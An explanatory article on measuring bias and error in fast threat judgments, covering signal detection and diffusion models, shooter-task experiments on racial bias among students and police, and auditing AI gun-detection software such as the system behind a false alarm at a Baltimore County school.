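# Bias and error in fast judgments of threat: what shooting experiments show and how to audit AI systems that make such judgments

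## How errors in threat judgments are counted

A threat judgment is a decision about whether a person or object is dangerous enough to act against. Police officers, soldiers and security guards make such judgments, sometimes in under a second. Software now makes them too, most visibly in schools, where programs search camera footage for guns. Since the early 2000s psychologists have studied whether people's errors in these judgments fall more heavily on some groups than on others, often with the first-person shooter task, a computer game in which people press "shoot" or "don't shoot" when shown pictures of armed and unarmed men. To answer the same question about software, an auditor needs a way of counting errors that works for both people and programs.

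### Four outcomes

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection software processed footage of him from a school camera. It had to judge only whether the object in his hand was a gun, and it issued an alert for a possible gun. According to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%.

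The object either is a gun or is not, and the judge (a person or a program) either answers "gun" or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Answering "gun" to a real gun is a hit, and failing to do so is a miss. Not answering "gun" to a harmless object is a correct rejection, and answering "gun" to one is a false alarm, as happened in the Kenwood alert.

Counts of these outcomes become useful when divided by the right totals. The hit rate is the share of real guns that the judge calls guns, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the judge calls guns. Its denominator is all the harmless objects the judge saw, including the great majority that raised no alarm. People often divide false alarms by the total number of alarms instead, which gives a very different figure.

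### Sensitivity and criterion

A guard who calls every object a gun has a perfect hit rate, so a hit rate alone cannot show whether a judge is good at telling guns from phones or merely inclined to say "gun". Signal detection theory measures these separately. The theory, as described in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), assumes that each object produces some impression of how gun-like it is, and that the judge answers "gun" when the impression is strong enough. Guns produce stronger impressions on average, but a dark phone at a bad angle can look more like a gun than a half-hidden pistol does. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves when plotted, one for harmless objects and one for guns.

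Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the judge's cut-off relative to the point where the curves cross. Both come from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) is 0, and 5% lies to the left of −1.64, so z(0.05) is −1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell guns from other things. A c of 0 means that the judge favours neither answer, and a negative c means that the judge leans toward saying "gun".

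Take an invented judge who sees 1,000 armed and 1,000 unarmed people from each of two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 885 | 933 |
| Misses | 115 | 67 |
| False alarms | 115 | 184 |
| Correct rejections | 885 | 816 |
| z(hit rate) | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.20 | −0.90 |
| d′ | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.30 |

The judge distinguishes armed from unarmed people equally well in both groups, but needs less evidence to call a member of group B armed. Overall accuracy is nearly the same, at 88.5% for group A and 87.5% for group B. Yet the judge is 60% more likely to call an unarmed member of group B armed than an unarmed member of group A. The lower threshold also means that the judge misses fewer armed members of group B.

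The right remedy depends on which of the two quantities differs. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items later in a shift. This is usually because their criterion has changed, but remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

A person's impression and cut-off are both hidden, so a researcher has to infer them from the errors. For a machine they are often on record, as the score the software computes and the alert threshold somebody set. But a single threshold for everybody can still amount to a different criterion for each group. Suppose that guns and harmless objects both score 0.3 standard deviations higher when a member of group B holds them. A single threshold then produces exactly the figures in the table above.

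Correll, Park and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of stereotypes on decisions to shoot*, found such a difference among American students playing the shooter game. The average c was −0.21 for Black targets and −0.04 for White ones, with no significant difference in d′. A lower c does not by itself show that more unarmed people get shot. When Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, gave a similar game to 208 German police officers and 237 civilians, c was lower for Arab than for White targets. The difference came from fewer misses when Arab targets were armed, while false alarms against unarmed Arab and unarmed White targets did not differ significantly. An auditor who reported only c would overstate how prone these officers were to shooting unarmed Arab men, so the two error rates belong next to it.

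The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes with the cut-off, and a difference in readiness can be mistaken for a difference in ability. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this assumption can be tested with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. A machine's scores are already graded, so an auditor who has them can check. A second problem arises when a detector makes no errors of one kind. A good detector may raise no false alarms in a test of 200 harmless objects, and z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases behind each, before computing the rates. Zero out of 200 then becomes 0.5 out of 201, or about 0.25%.

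### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

In the original shooter game half of the targets are armed. Outside the laboratory almost nobody is, and that changes what an alarm means.

Imagine a detector that sees 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 carry guns. It catches 95% of the guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. By the measures above this is a superb judge, with a d′ of about 4.7 and a c of about +0.7, which means that it leans towards *not* raising the alarm. It produces 9 or 10 true alarms. It also produces about 1,000 false ones, because 0.1% of 999,990 people is a thousand people. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, comes out just under 1%. In general,

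precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

where the base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats.

Catching every gun would barely raise the detector's precision, because only 10 of its 1,010 alarms would be correct, which is still about 1%. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one harmless person in 100,000. Yet if a vendor tested the original detector on pictures of which half showed guns, its precision would be 99.9%. Precision depends on how common guns are where the detector is used, so a figure from a test set with many guns does not predict its precision in a school corridor.

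An overall false alarm rate can also hide differences between groups. If the million people are split into two groups of 500,000 with five guns in each, and the false alarm rate is 0.05% in the first group and 0.15% in the second, the overall rate is still 0.1%. But 250 harmless people in the first group face a false alarm, compared with 750 in the second.

People easily mix up these quantities, as happened with the Baltimore County figures. The students who sued over the Kenwood incident allege that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives, and they cite Maryland's education inspector general. Matthews pointed out that the inspector general's findings were more specific. Omnilert's monitoring service screened out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that it then forwarded to the school system over two years, fewer than 1% required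 a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flags lead to about 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four calls. Some of the alerts that didn't require a call were still reasonable, because they involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An auditor therefore has to decide before counting whether a false positive is an alert that did not need the police or one that did not involve a gun.

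None of these percentages is a false alarm rate, because calculating one requires the number of harmless people and objects that the cameras recorded. The district's software searches footage from about 9,500 cameras, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, so the rate per harmless person could be tiny. A record of alerts also can't reveal misses, since a gun that the software fails to detect generates no alert. A separate lawsuit, on which the court has not ruled, alleges such a miss at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student was killed in a shooting in January 2025.

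### What the machine is there to do

The same four outcomes apply whether a machine raises an alarm or acts directly on its judgments, but their consequences differ. Omnilert's software raises an alarm, and people decide how to respond. A false alarm takes up their attention, and if they fail to stop it, it can end with officers pointing guns at teenagers. Other machines could act without a person's decision, for example by locking a building or firing a weapon, and then the false alarm itself would be the harmful act.

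A machine may also have a veto, meaning that it can block an action chosen by a person or another system. For example, a police pistol might fire only if its camera detects a weapon in the target's hand. If the camera mistakes a phone for a gun, the veto does not block the shot. This is a false alarm, even though the pistol appears to work normally. If the camera misses a real gun, the pistol does not fire when the officer pulls the trigger, and everyone will notice. An auditor who counts only the times the veto blocked a shot would therefore miss every false alarm.

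The results of a veto also depend on the errors of whoever chose the action. Suppose officers wrongly decide to fire at 20 unarmed people from group A and 40 from group B, and the camera wrongly detects a weapon in 10% of the cases in each group. Two people from group A and four from group B are then shot. Although the camera's error rates are equal, twice as many people are shot from group B as from group A, the same ratio as without the camera.

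Time pressure makes all of this harder, partly because it leaves no time for a second look. Radiologists once found that they disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they applied different criteria. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, they solved this by going through all the images with a lenient criterion and then re-examining the positive ones with a strict criterion. Gun detection in Baltimore County has the same design, and at Kenwood the second look gave the right answer. According to the timeline of Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety officials and a police representative had cancelled it by 7:06. The police came anyway because this correct judgment was not passed on. The principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the original alert to the school's resource officer at 7:17. Someone with less than a second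 to decide has no later chance to correct an error, so any tendency to favor one answer directly affects the result.

A deadline also means that something happens even when the judge has not answered. In the version of the shooter game with a 730-millisecond limit, Correll and colleagues recorded wrong answers on 7.79% of trials and no answer in time on another 7.74%. The four outcomes don't include late trials, so counting only wrong answers would miss about half of the failures. Players lose points for late answers in the game, but in a real system a default takes effect. The pistol with the slow camera either fires or stays locked, depending on what its designers chose. An auditor should therefore classify a late answer by what the system did by default. For example, if the pistol fires by default and the target was holding a phone, the auditor should count a false alarm.

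### Unequal errors and intent

Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had contributed to the alert. The inspector general had also received complaints that the software singled out students of color. The report concluded that the system "did not show any bias" in flagging a potential threat because, according to The Banner's account, the software doesn't factor in race or gender and analyzes only a moving object.

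That reason concerns what the designers built the software to consider, and it leaves open whether harmless students of different groups set off alerts at different rates. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors for some groups than for others, for instance if a dark object stands out less clearly against a dark hand, or if some schools have worse lighting. One incident cannot show whether this happens with Omnilert's product, because that requires counting errors for each group.

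Conversely, a higher false alarm rate for one group, which auditors call a disparate error, does not prove that anybody wanted it. Even in people, Stelter and colleagues found that the size of the bias in a shooting game was largely unrelated to how strongly participants said they preferred social hierarchy or wanted to avoid prejudice. This may be partly because a game of 80 trials measures each person's bias only roughly, but the result is still a reason not to infer motives from errors.

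Showing intent requires a different kind of evidence, such as design documents, internal messages and testimony. The experiments and audits discussed from here on measure differences in error rates. Those differences matter whatever anyone intended, because a student handcuffed by mistake is harmed just as much if no one meant the software to treat people differently by race.

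## What button-press shooting experiments found

To learn whether errors fall more heavily on one group, a researcher needs many judgments in which the person's group changes but the object he is holding does not. Real shootings do not provide that. In February 1999, four plain-clothes officers in the Bronx fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed 22-year-old West African immigrant who had reached into his pocket, and killed him. Nobody can tell from this one case whether the officers would have waited longer if Diallo had been White. Psychologists therefore studied the decision on a computer, where they could repeat it many times with Black and White men.

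### Naming an object after seeing a face

In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne published the weapon identification task. On each trial, a Black or White man's face appears on the screen, followed 200 milliseconds later by a picture of a gun or a hand tool. The participant has to decide whether the object is a gun or a tool, and the face is irrelevant to the answer.

The face still affected the answers. According to the summary in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002), Payne's participants identified guns faster after a Black face and tools faster after a White one. In a second experiment, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face. Their accuracy with actual guns did not depend on the face.

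Payne wanted to separate what participants could see from what they fell back on when they lost control of the answer. The method he used, process dissociation, assumes that a participant on each trial either controls the answer, which is then correct, or fails to and answers from habit. Two quantities follow:

control = share of guns called "gun" − share of tools called "gun"

automatic bias = share of tools called "gun" ÷ (1 − control)

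Suppose a participant answers "gun" to 90% of guns and 20% of tools after a Black face, and to 85% of guns and 15% of tools after a White face. Control is 0.70 in both cases, but the automatic bias is 0.67 after the Black face and 0.50 after the White one. The participant distinguishes guns from tools equally well after either face but guesses "gun" more often after the Black face. Control and automatic bias resemble d′ and c, although they rest on different assumptions.

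In *Best laid plans* (2002), Payne and his colleagues drew some participants' attention to race, and the automatic bias grew whether these participants meant to use race or to avoid using it. In an Ohio State News article, *Whites more likely to misidentify tools as guns when linked to black faces*, Payne compared the errors in one such experiment to being tongue-tied, because people knew what they had seen but gave the wrong answer under time pressure. He added that police officers often see the object less clearly, so distorted perception may cause further errors on the street. Later researchers have reliably replicated the basic effect, according to a dissertation by Laukenmann, but they still disagree about the mental process behind it.

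### The shooter game

In Correll and colleagues' first-person shooter task, players decide whether to shoot a man, rather than just name an object. Each trial begins with one to four empty scenes, such as a park or a train station, each lasting between half a second and a second. A man then appears in the last scene, holding either a gun or a harmless object, which in the original version was a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet. The player presses "shoot" with one hand or "don't shoot" with the other, and the game immediately shows whether the answer was right.

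The original game had 80 trials, 20 for each combination of Black or White man and gun or harmless object. Ten Black and ten White men posed for the pictures, and each appeared twice with a gun and twice without. A man who happened to look menacing therefore appeared equally often armed and unarmed.

Players earn 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. They lose 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. A player who pressed buttons without looking would lose an average of 5 points with each "shoot" and 17.5 with each "don't shoot", so the game favors shooting. Correll and colleagues chose these values to weakly imitate the stakes an officer faces. The payoffs can explain why players lean toward shooting in general, but not a difference between Black and White targets, because they are the same for both.

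Forty Colorado undergraduates, nearly all White, had 850 milliseconds to respond. Another 44 played for money and had 630 milliseconds, and the researchers excluded five of them for running out of time too often.

| | White targets | Black targets |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to shoot an armed man (850 ms limit) | 554 ms | 544 ms |
| Average time to press "don't shoot" for an unarmed man (850 ms limit) | 623 ms | 634 ms |
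| Armed men not shot (630 ms limit) | 2.46 of 20 | 1.48 of 20 |
| Unarmed men shot (630 ms limit) | 2.40 of 20 | 3.29 of 20 |

With the longer limit, players made errors on only about 4% of trials, and the bias showed mainly in their speed. With the shorter limit, the bias appeared in their errors instead of their speed. The diffusion model of decision-making can help to explain this shift. Sensitivity (d′) under the shorter limit was nearly identical for the two groups, at 2.47 for White targets and 2.48 for Black targets. The criterion was 0.03 for White targets and −0.24 for Black targets, so players needed less evidence before shooting a Black man.

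The last row of the table is less reliable than the others. Under the shorter limit, six pictures caused far more errors than the rest. More than 90% of players shot one particular unarmed Black man, and another target had a stripe on his shorts that a hurried player could mistake for a gun. The figures above exclude these six pictures. When Correll and colleagues put them back, the difference for armed men remained significant, but the difference for unarmed men did not. With only 20 pictures of each kind, a few misleading ones can change the result, and the same is true of a picture set used to test an AI system.

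In a test after these two experiments, players could not reliably pick out which men they had seen. Yet race registers early. The laboratory's website, University of Colorado Boulder's *Police Officer's Dilemma*, describes recordings in which players' brain activity began to differ between Black and White targets about 230 milliseconds after the man appeared. Players whose brain activity differed more showed more bias in the game.

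Correll and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out who shows the bias. Among 45 students, the size of the bias was almost unrelated to their own beliefs about whether Black people are dangerous (a correlation of 0.05), but it rose with how strongly they thought White Americans in general hold this belief (0.37). The researchers concluded that knowing a stereotype may be enough to produce the bias. They then recruited adults at bus stations, malls and food courts in Denver and compared 25 Black players with 21 White players. Black players shot armed Black men 11 milliseconds faster than armed White men and took 14 milliseconds longer to respond to unarmed Black men than to unarmed White men. White players showed the same pattern, with differences of 12 and 13 milliseconds. This fits the idea that the bias comes from a shared culture, although samples this small could have missed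 a moderate difference between Black and White players.

### What 42 studies add up to

By 2015 there were enough such experiments to combine. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled 42 of them in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (2015) and looked at five measures separately. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval:

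- Players shot armed Black targets faster than armed White ones, by 0.13 (0.06 to 0.19).
- They were slower to press "don't shoot" for unarmed Black targets, by 0.11 (0.05 to 0.18).
- They set a lower criterion for Black targets, by 0.19 (0.01 to 0.37).
- For false alarms, the abstract claims no overall difference between Black and White targets. It reports that in states with permissive gun laws, players shot unarmed Black targets at a higher rate than unarmed White ones.
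- For sensitivity, it likewise claims no overall difference.

These effects are small. In the original experiment with the longer limit, players' average times had a standard deviation of roughly 40 milliseconds, so an effect of 0.13 standard deviations is about 5 milliseconds. In the one with the shorter limit, the criterion, c, had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an effect of 0.19 standard deviations is about 0.06. If a player with a d′ of 2.48 lowers c from 0 to −0.06, the share of unarmed men shot rises from 10.8% to 11.9%, and the share of armed men missed falls from 10.8% to 9.7%. Each share changes by about one percentage point, whereas the original experiment found a gap of more than four points for unarmed men. Anyone who knows only that famous early result will therefore expect a larger effect.

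News reports and research papers tend to describe the result for false alarms imprecisely. KBIA (2015), a public radio station in Missouri, reported that people were more likely to shoot if the target was Black, without distinguishing armed from unarmed targets. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* mentioned that false alarms were more frequent in states with permissive gun laws, but left out the comparison with White targets. *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2022) cites the meta-analysis after stating that players shoot unarmed Black targets more often than unarmed White targets, although the meta-analysis's abstract reports that difference only for states with permissive gun laws.

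Individual experiments gave mixed results on whether players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men. With the 850-millisecond limit, Correll and colleagues found no significant difference in their first experiment but did find one in their third, where players shot 0.65 of every 20 unarmed Black men and 0.33 of every 20 unarmed White men. The Colorado laboratory's website calls the evidence of bias "robust", including the evidence on shooting unarmed men. That word is fair for the results on speed but too strong for those on shooting unarmed men.

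Publication bias could make even the small averages too large. Journals have tended to prefer studies that find an effect, and a pooled average cannot include results that were never reported. The interval for the criterion comes within 0.01 of zero, so a modest number of missing null results could erase that effect. The two differences in speed could shrink more before disappearing. States with loose gun laws differ from other states in many other ways, any of which might explain the higher false alarm rate.

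### Police officers and civilians

Most players in these experiments were students, who have never had to make such a decision. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) tested 124 police officers in Denver and 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar. For comparison, they tested 127 civilians recruited at Denver's motor vehicle offices. All participants had 850 milliseconds to respond.

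The bias in speed was similar in all three samples. Denver officers, for example, took 560 milliseconds to shoot an armed Black man and 572 to shoot an armed White man. They took 653 milliseconds to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man and 637 for an unarmed White man. Officers were better than civilians at telling guns from other objects, with a d′ of about 3.5 compared with 3.2.

The pattern was different for the criterion, which civilians set at −0.087 for Black targets and −0.026 for White targets, a significant gap. Among Denver officers the gap was smaller and fell just short of significance (−0.032 and 0.006), and among officers from other states there was practically none (0.014 and 0.009). This does not establish that police officers are less biased than civilians in their final decisions, because a significant gap in one sample and a non-significant gap in another do not show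 that the gaps differ. A direct test across all three samples gave a p-value of 0.16, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 16% of the time. Players also made errors on fewer than 5% of trials, so each person's criterion was estimated from only a few mistakes.

Correll and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the 630-millisecond limit, using 31 officers and 45 civilians. This time 16% of answers were wrong, and another 17% of trials ended without an answer in time. The civilians' criterion (c) was −0.302 for Black targets and −0.185 for White targets, and the officers' was −0.072 for Black targets and −0.122 for White targets. A civilian with the average c and d′ in this experiment would shoot about 35% of unarmed Black men and 29% of unarmed White men. An average officer would shoot about 13% and 17%. The officers' criterion was not significantly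 lower for White targets than for Black targets, and the difference between officers and civilians again narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Officers received $50 for taking part and civilians $20, so some of the civilians' poorer performance may reflect less effort.

To test whether training could explain the officers' results, the researchers had 58 students play the game twice on one day and twice again two days later. The students set a lower criterion for Black targets in the first game of each day, but the gap disappeared by the second. The bias in their speed did not change. About 15 minutes of practice thus improved decisions briefly, without making it any easier to respond to an unarmed Black man or an armed White one. Police recruits in Denver spent about 72 hours in weapons training, which may have a more lasting effect, but people who choose to become officers may also differ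 from other people before they are trained.

Other researchers have had mixed results with police. Stelter and colleagues' 2022 review describes studies in which officers showed bias only in the early trials, one in which special-unit officers showed more bias in their criterion than patrol officers or civilians, and one that found no bias on any measure. Most of these studies tested few officers, and small samples can produce such disagreement even when the underlying effect is the same across studies.

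### Arab and White targets in Germany

The same 2022 paper reports three larger studies of its own, which compared Arab with White targets. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which left them less freedom to pick whichever analysis happened to show a bias.

The first study tested 230 students at a police academy in Hamburg, 95 of whom had experience on the job, and 100 civilians. With a time limit of 630 milliseconds, neither group showed any bias in speed, errors or criterion. The second study tested 290 police students and civilians with a limit of 850 milliseconds and found bias on all three measures in both groups. The third tested 191 civilians online with the 850-millisecond limit and found nearly the same result.

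The null result casts some doubt on the American findings, because the Hamburg study used the same 630-millisecond limit that had revealed biased errors in Colorado, and had more than eight times as many participants as the Colorado experiment that introduced it. Haste may have caused so many careless errors that they hid a small bias, but the pictures, the target group and the country were also different. Stelter and colleagues also did not assign people at random to the two limits, so something other than the limit may explain why their own studies differed. At the least, results from a single time limit are a poor basis for concluding that a judge is free of bias.

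When the German players showed a bias, it was largely in how they responded to armed men. They shot armed Arab men faster than armed White men and were less likely to wrongly hold fire. The 2026 study by Stelter and colleagues, discussed earlier, showed the same pattern. The difference in errors was 0.23 standard deviations for armed targets and 0.06 for unarmed targets. The interval for unarmed targets ran from −0.03 to 0.16, so a small bias against unarmed Arab men is possible but not established. Armed White men benefited most clearly from the bias, because players more often failed to shoot them. This is still unequal treatment, and it would put an officer facing an armed White man at greater risk, but it is a different injustice from the killing of Diallo, who was unarmed.

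Officers and civilians again performed alike. The bias in speed averaged 6 milliseconds among officers and 7 among civilians. Individual officers' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 milliseconds, and formed roughly a bell curve. Stelter and colleagues take this shape as a sign that the bias is not confined to a few officers. They may be right, but random variation over 80 trials would also produce a rough bell curve, and it could easily hide a small group with a strong bias.

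### What feeds the bias

If the bias comes from an association between a group and danger, strengthening or weakening that association should change the bias. The police study found tentative evidence of this. Among the officers from 14 states, the bias in speed was larger for those who worked in bigger cities and in districts with more violent crime or more Black residents. However, the correlations were about 0.2 to 0.3, and the study tested more than 20 characteristics, so about one would be expected to look significant by chance. None of the characteristics predicted bias in the criterion.

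Experiments give better evidence because the researcher decides who is exposed to what. In the first experiment in *The influence of stereotypes on decisions to shoot*, Correll and colleagues gave 70 students a newspaper article about a string of armed robberies, supposedly for a memory test. Half read that the robbers were Black and half that they were White, with matching police sketches. They all then played the shooter game with a time limit of 730 milliseconds. Students who had read about Black robbers set their criterion at −0.22 for Black targets and 0.05 for White targets. Those who had read about White robbers set it at −0.19 and −0.12, a difference that was not significant.

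So the article about White robbers reduced the gap by making students readier to shoot White men. It didn't change their criterion for Black men, which was low in both conditions. The experiment also had no group that read about something else, so we can't tell whether the article about Black robbers increased the bias. The gap after that article was 0.27, the same as Correll and colleagues had found in 2002 among students who had read no article. The time limits differed, but the match suggests that reading about Black criminals may have left the students' bias unchanged.

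In the next experiment, the researchers assigned 92 students to one of three versions of the game, which differed in how often Black and White men were armed. After 64 trials of their version, all the students played the original 80-trial game, in which race and weapons were unrelated. The last column shows how much faster they responded in this second game to armed Black and unarmed White men than to unarmed Black and armed White men.

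| First game | Armed Black | Armed White | Unarmed Black | Unarmed White | Bias in second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men more often armed | 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 30.5 ms |
| No link | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 20.4 ms |
| White men more often armed | 12 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 13.3 ms |

The bias rose steadily with the pairing in the first game, a significant trend (p = 0.033) that appeared only in speed. Students made errors on about 3% of trials, and their errors did not depend on which version they had played. Students who played the reversed version still showed a significant bias.

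Students also noticed the imbalance more readily in the version with more armed Black men. When asked how often they had seen each kind of target, those who had played that version reported about half of the true imbalance. Those who had played the reversed version reported almost none, although the imbalance was just as strong. In a further experiment with 75 students, those who had played the version with more armed Black men reacted faster to words such as "threat" and "weapon" when the correct button was the one they also used for Black names. The reversed version produced no such effect. Reactions to general positive and negative words did not differ between versions, so the game seems to have affected how strongly students linked Black people with danger rather than how much they liked them.

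How common guns are may also matter. *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race*, a thesis on the game, found that when guns were rarer, racial bias toward armed targets was generally larger and false alarms were fewer. Guns are far rarer outside the laboratory than in any version of the game, so the size of the bias there is hard to predict from a game in which half the men are armed. Still pictures make it harder because they leave out movement, speech and whatever happened beforehand. Researchers have tried to include these by using realistic police simulators.

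The experiment with pairings suggests a hypothesis about software. A gun detector also learns from examples, and its training pictures may show one group with guns more often than another. It would need no stereotype to pick this up. Suppose a program learns from pictures in the proportions of the first row of the table, can tell which group a person belongs to, and detects guns equally well in both groups with a d′ of 2.5. For Black men the odds of a gun are 20 to 12, and for White men they are 12 to 20. The criterion that produces the fewest errors on those pictures is

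c = −ln(odds of a gun) ÷ d′

The criterion is about −0.20 for Black men and +0.20 for White men. This gap is wider than any Correll and colleagues found in their players. If the program keeps these criteria in a place where both groups are armed equally often, it flags about 15% of unarmed Black men and 7% of unarmed White men.

Only testing can show whether a real detector behaves like this. Its designers may have cropped the pictures so tightly that the person isn't visible, or the gun may be so distinctive that other clues don't help the program. An auditor with access to the training data can start by counting how often each group appears with a weapon and without one. If the developer can retrain the program, a stronger test is to copy the students' experiment by training one version on each set of pairings, running all the versions on the same balanced pictures, and comparing their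 false alarm rates. Some of the students' bias remained after the reversed game, so an auditor could also check what the program learned before being trained on the gun pictures. Many image programs first learn from a large general collection of pictures, and balancing the gun pictures alone may not undo that.

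## How a deadline turns a bias into errors

In the original shooter game, the bias appeared mainly in players' speed when they had 850 milliseconds to respond and in their errors when they had 630. Signal detection theory cannot connect these results because d′ and c depend only on players' answers, not their response times. The diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, predicts answers and response times together.

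### Evidence that builds up over time

The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence. When a player sees a man holding a phone, the total starts somewhere between an upper boundary, which stands for "shoot", and a lower boundary, which stands for "don't shoot". The total moves as the player takes in more information. A glint of metal may push it up for a moment, but on average a phone moves it down. When the total reaches a boundary, the player presses the matching button.

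Four quantities determine which button that is and how long it takes:

- The starting point is where the total begins, as a fraction of the distance between the boundaries. At 0.5 neither answer has a head start, and above 0.5 "shoot" has one.
- The drift rate is how strongly the incoming evidence points to one answer per second, on average. It is positive for "shoot" and negative for "don't shoot".
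- The boundary separation is how much evidence the player gathers before answering. Wider boundaries make answers slower but more accurate, because a brief run of misleading evidence is less likely to reach the wrong one. Some papers call this threshold separation.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as registering the picture and moving a finger.

A deadline acts mainly on the boundary separation, because a player with less time has to settle for less evidence. For a player who starts at the midpoint, two formulas give the consequences. The drift rate in them is the strength of the evidence for the correct answer:

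share of errors = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(drift rate × boundary separation))

average decision time = boundary separation × (1 − 2 × share of errors) ÷ (2 × drift rate)

Suppose a harmless object produces a drift rate of 3.0 towards "don't shoot" when a White man holds it and 2.5 when a Black man does. The boundary separations in the table are close to researchers' estimates for time limits of 850 and 630 milliseconds.

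| | Unarmed White men shot | Unarmed Black men shot | Decision time, White | Decision time, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide boundaries (1.36) | 1.7% | 3.2% | 219 ms | 254 ms |
| Narrow boundaries (1.00) | 4.7% | 7.6% | 151 ms | 170 ms |
| Narrow boundaries, both drift rates 0.9 weaker | 10.9% | 16.8% | 186 ms | 208 ms |

With wide boundaries, the player rarely shoots an unarmed man of either group, but takes 35 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot if the man is Black. Narrowing the boundaries nearly halves the gap in time and almost doubles the gap in errors. Time pressure also seems to weaken the evidence that players extract from the picture, and the last row includes this effect. The gap in errors is then about six percentage points, although the drift rates for the two groups differ by 0.5 in every row. A real deadline also cuts off the slowest answers, so the remaining times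 for the two groups look more alike.

### Four experiments with the shooter game

*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) fitted the diffusion model to four data sets. All the players were undergraduates who identified as White. Each completed between 80 and 320 trials, too few to estimate the four quantities reliably for one person. The researchers therefore used a hierarchical model, in which each player's answers also help to estimate the values for the others.

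The last two columns show how much further the drift rate moved towards "shoot" for Black men than for White men. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which each have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

| | Players | Time limit | Boundary separation | Armed men | Unarmed men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 56 | 850 ms | 1.36 | 0.62 (0.29 to 0.96) | 0.09 (−0.26 to 0.43) |
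| Study 2 | 116 | 630 ms | 1.04 | 0.34 (0.06 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.31) |
| Study 3 | 38 | 750 ms | 1.10 | 0.06 (−0.18 to 0.31) | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.52) |
| Study 4 | 108 | 630 ms | 0.99 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.39) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.38) |
| Pooled | | | | 0.19 (0.01 to 0.39) | 0.13 (−0.05 to 0.32) |

Shorter time limits went with narrower boundaries, as the model predicts, and with drift rates about 0.9 weaker. The last row of the earlier table is based on this difference in drift rates. The effect of race on the drift rate did not depend on the time limit.

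Study 1 shows that an analysis of errors alone can miss a bias. Players shot armed Black men faster than armed White men, and were slower to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. But they wrongly shot fewer unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, and c showed no credible difference between the groups. Someone who looked only at c would have reported no bias, or a slight one in the opposite direction.

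Study 4 had the most data, with 320 trials per player, and there the bias appeared in the errors.

| | Black targets | White targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed men shot | 31% | 28% |
| Armed men not shot | 22% | 24% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.772 | 0.706 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.496 | −0.583 |
| d′ | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.06 |

The d′ and c values here come from the average rates rather than from each player's rates. Players told guns from other objects about equally well for Black and White men, but were more inclined to shoot Black men. The gap in c is 0.08, less than a third of the 0.27 that Correll and colleagues found in 2002 with the same time limit. Even so, for every 100 unarmed men of each group, players shot three more Black men than White men.

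The pooled analysis used only the conditions that all four experiments shared. The estimate for armed men is 0.19, with an interval that just excludes zero, and the estimate for unarmed men is 0.13, with an interval that includes zero. These estimates are close and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the data do not establish that race matters less when the man is unarmed. Pleskac and colleagues do suggest that the effect is stronger for guns, which fits the German experiments, where the bias was mostly in responses to armed men.

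### A lower bar or different evidence

The signal detection figures suggest that players demanded less evidence before shooting a Black man. The simplest way to represent this in the diffusion model is a starting point closer to "shoot". This shift affects the quickest answers most, because later evidence can outweigh it, whereas a difference in drift rate keeps adding to the total for as long as the player looks. Response times can therefore help separate the two explanations even when the errors look the same.

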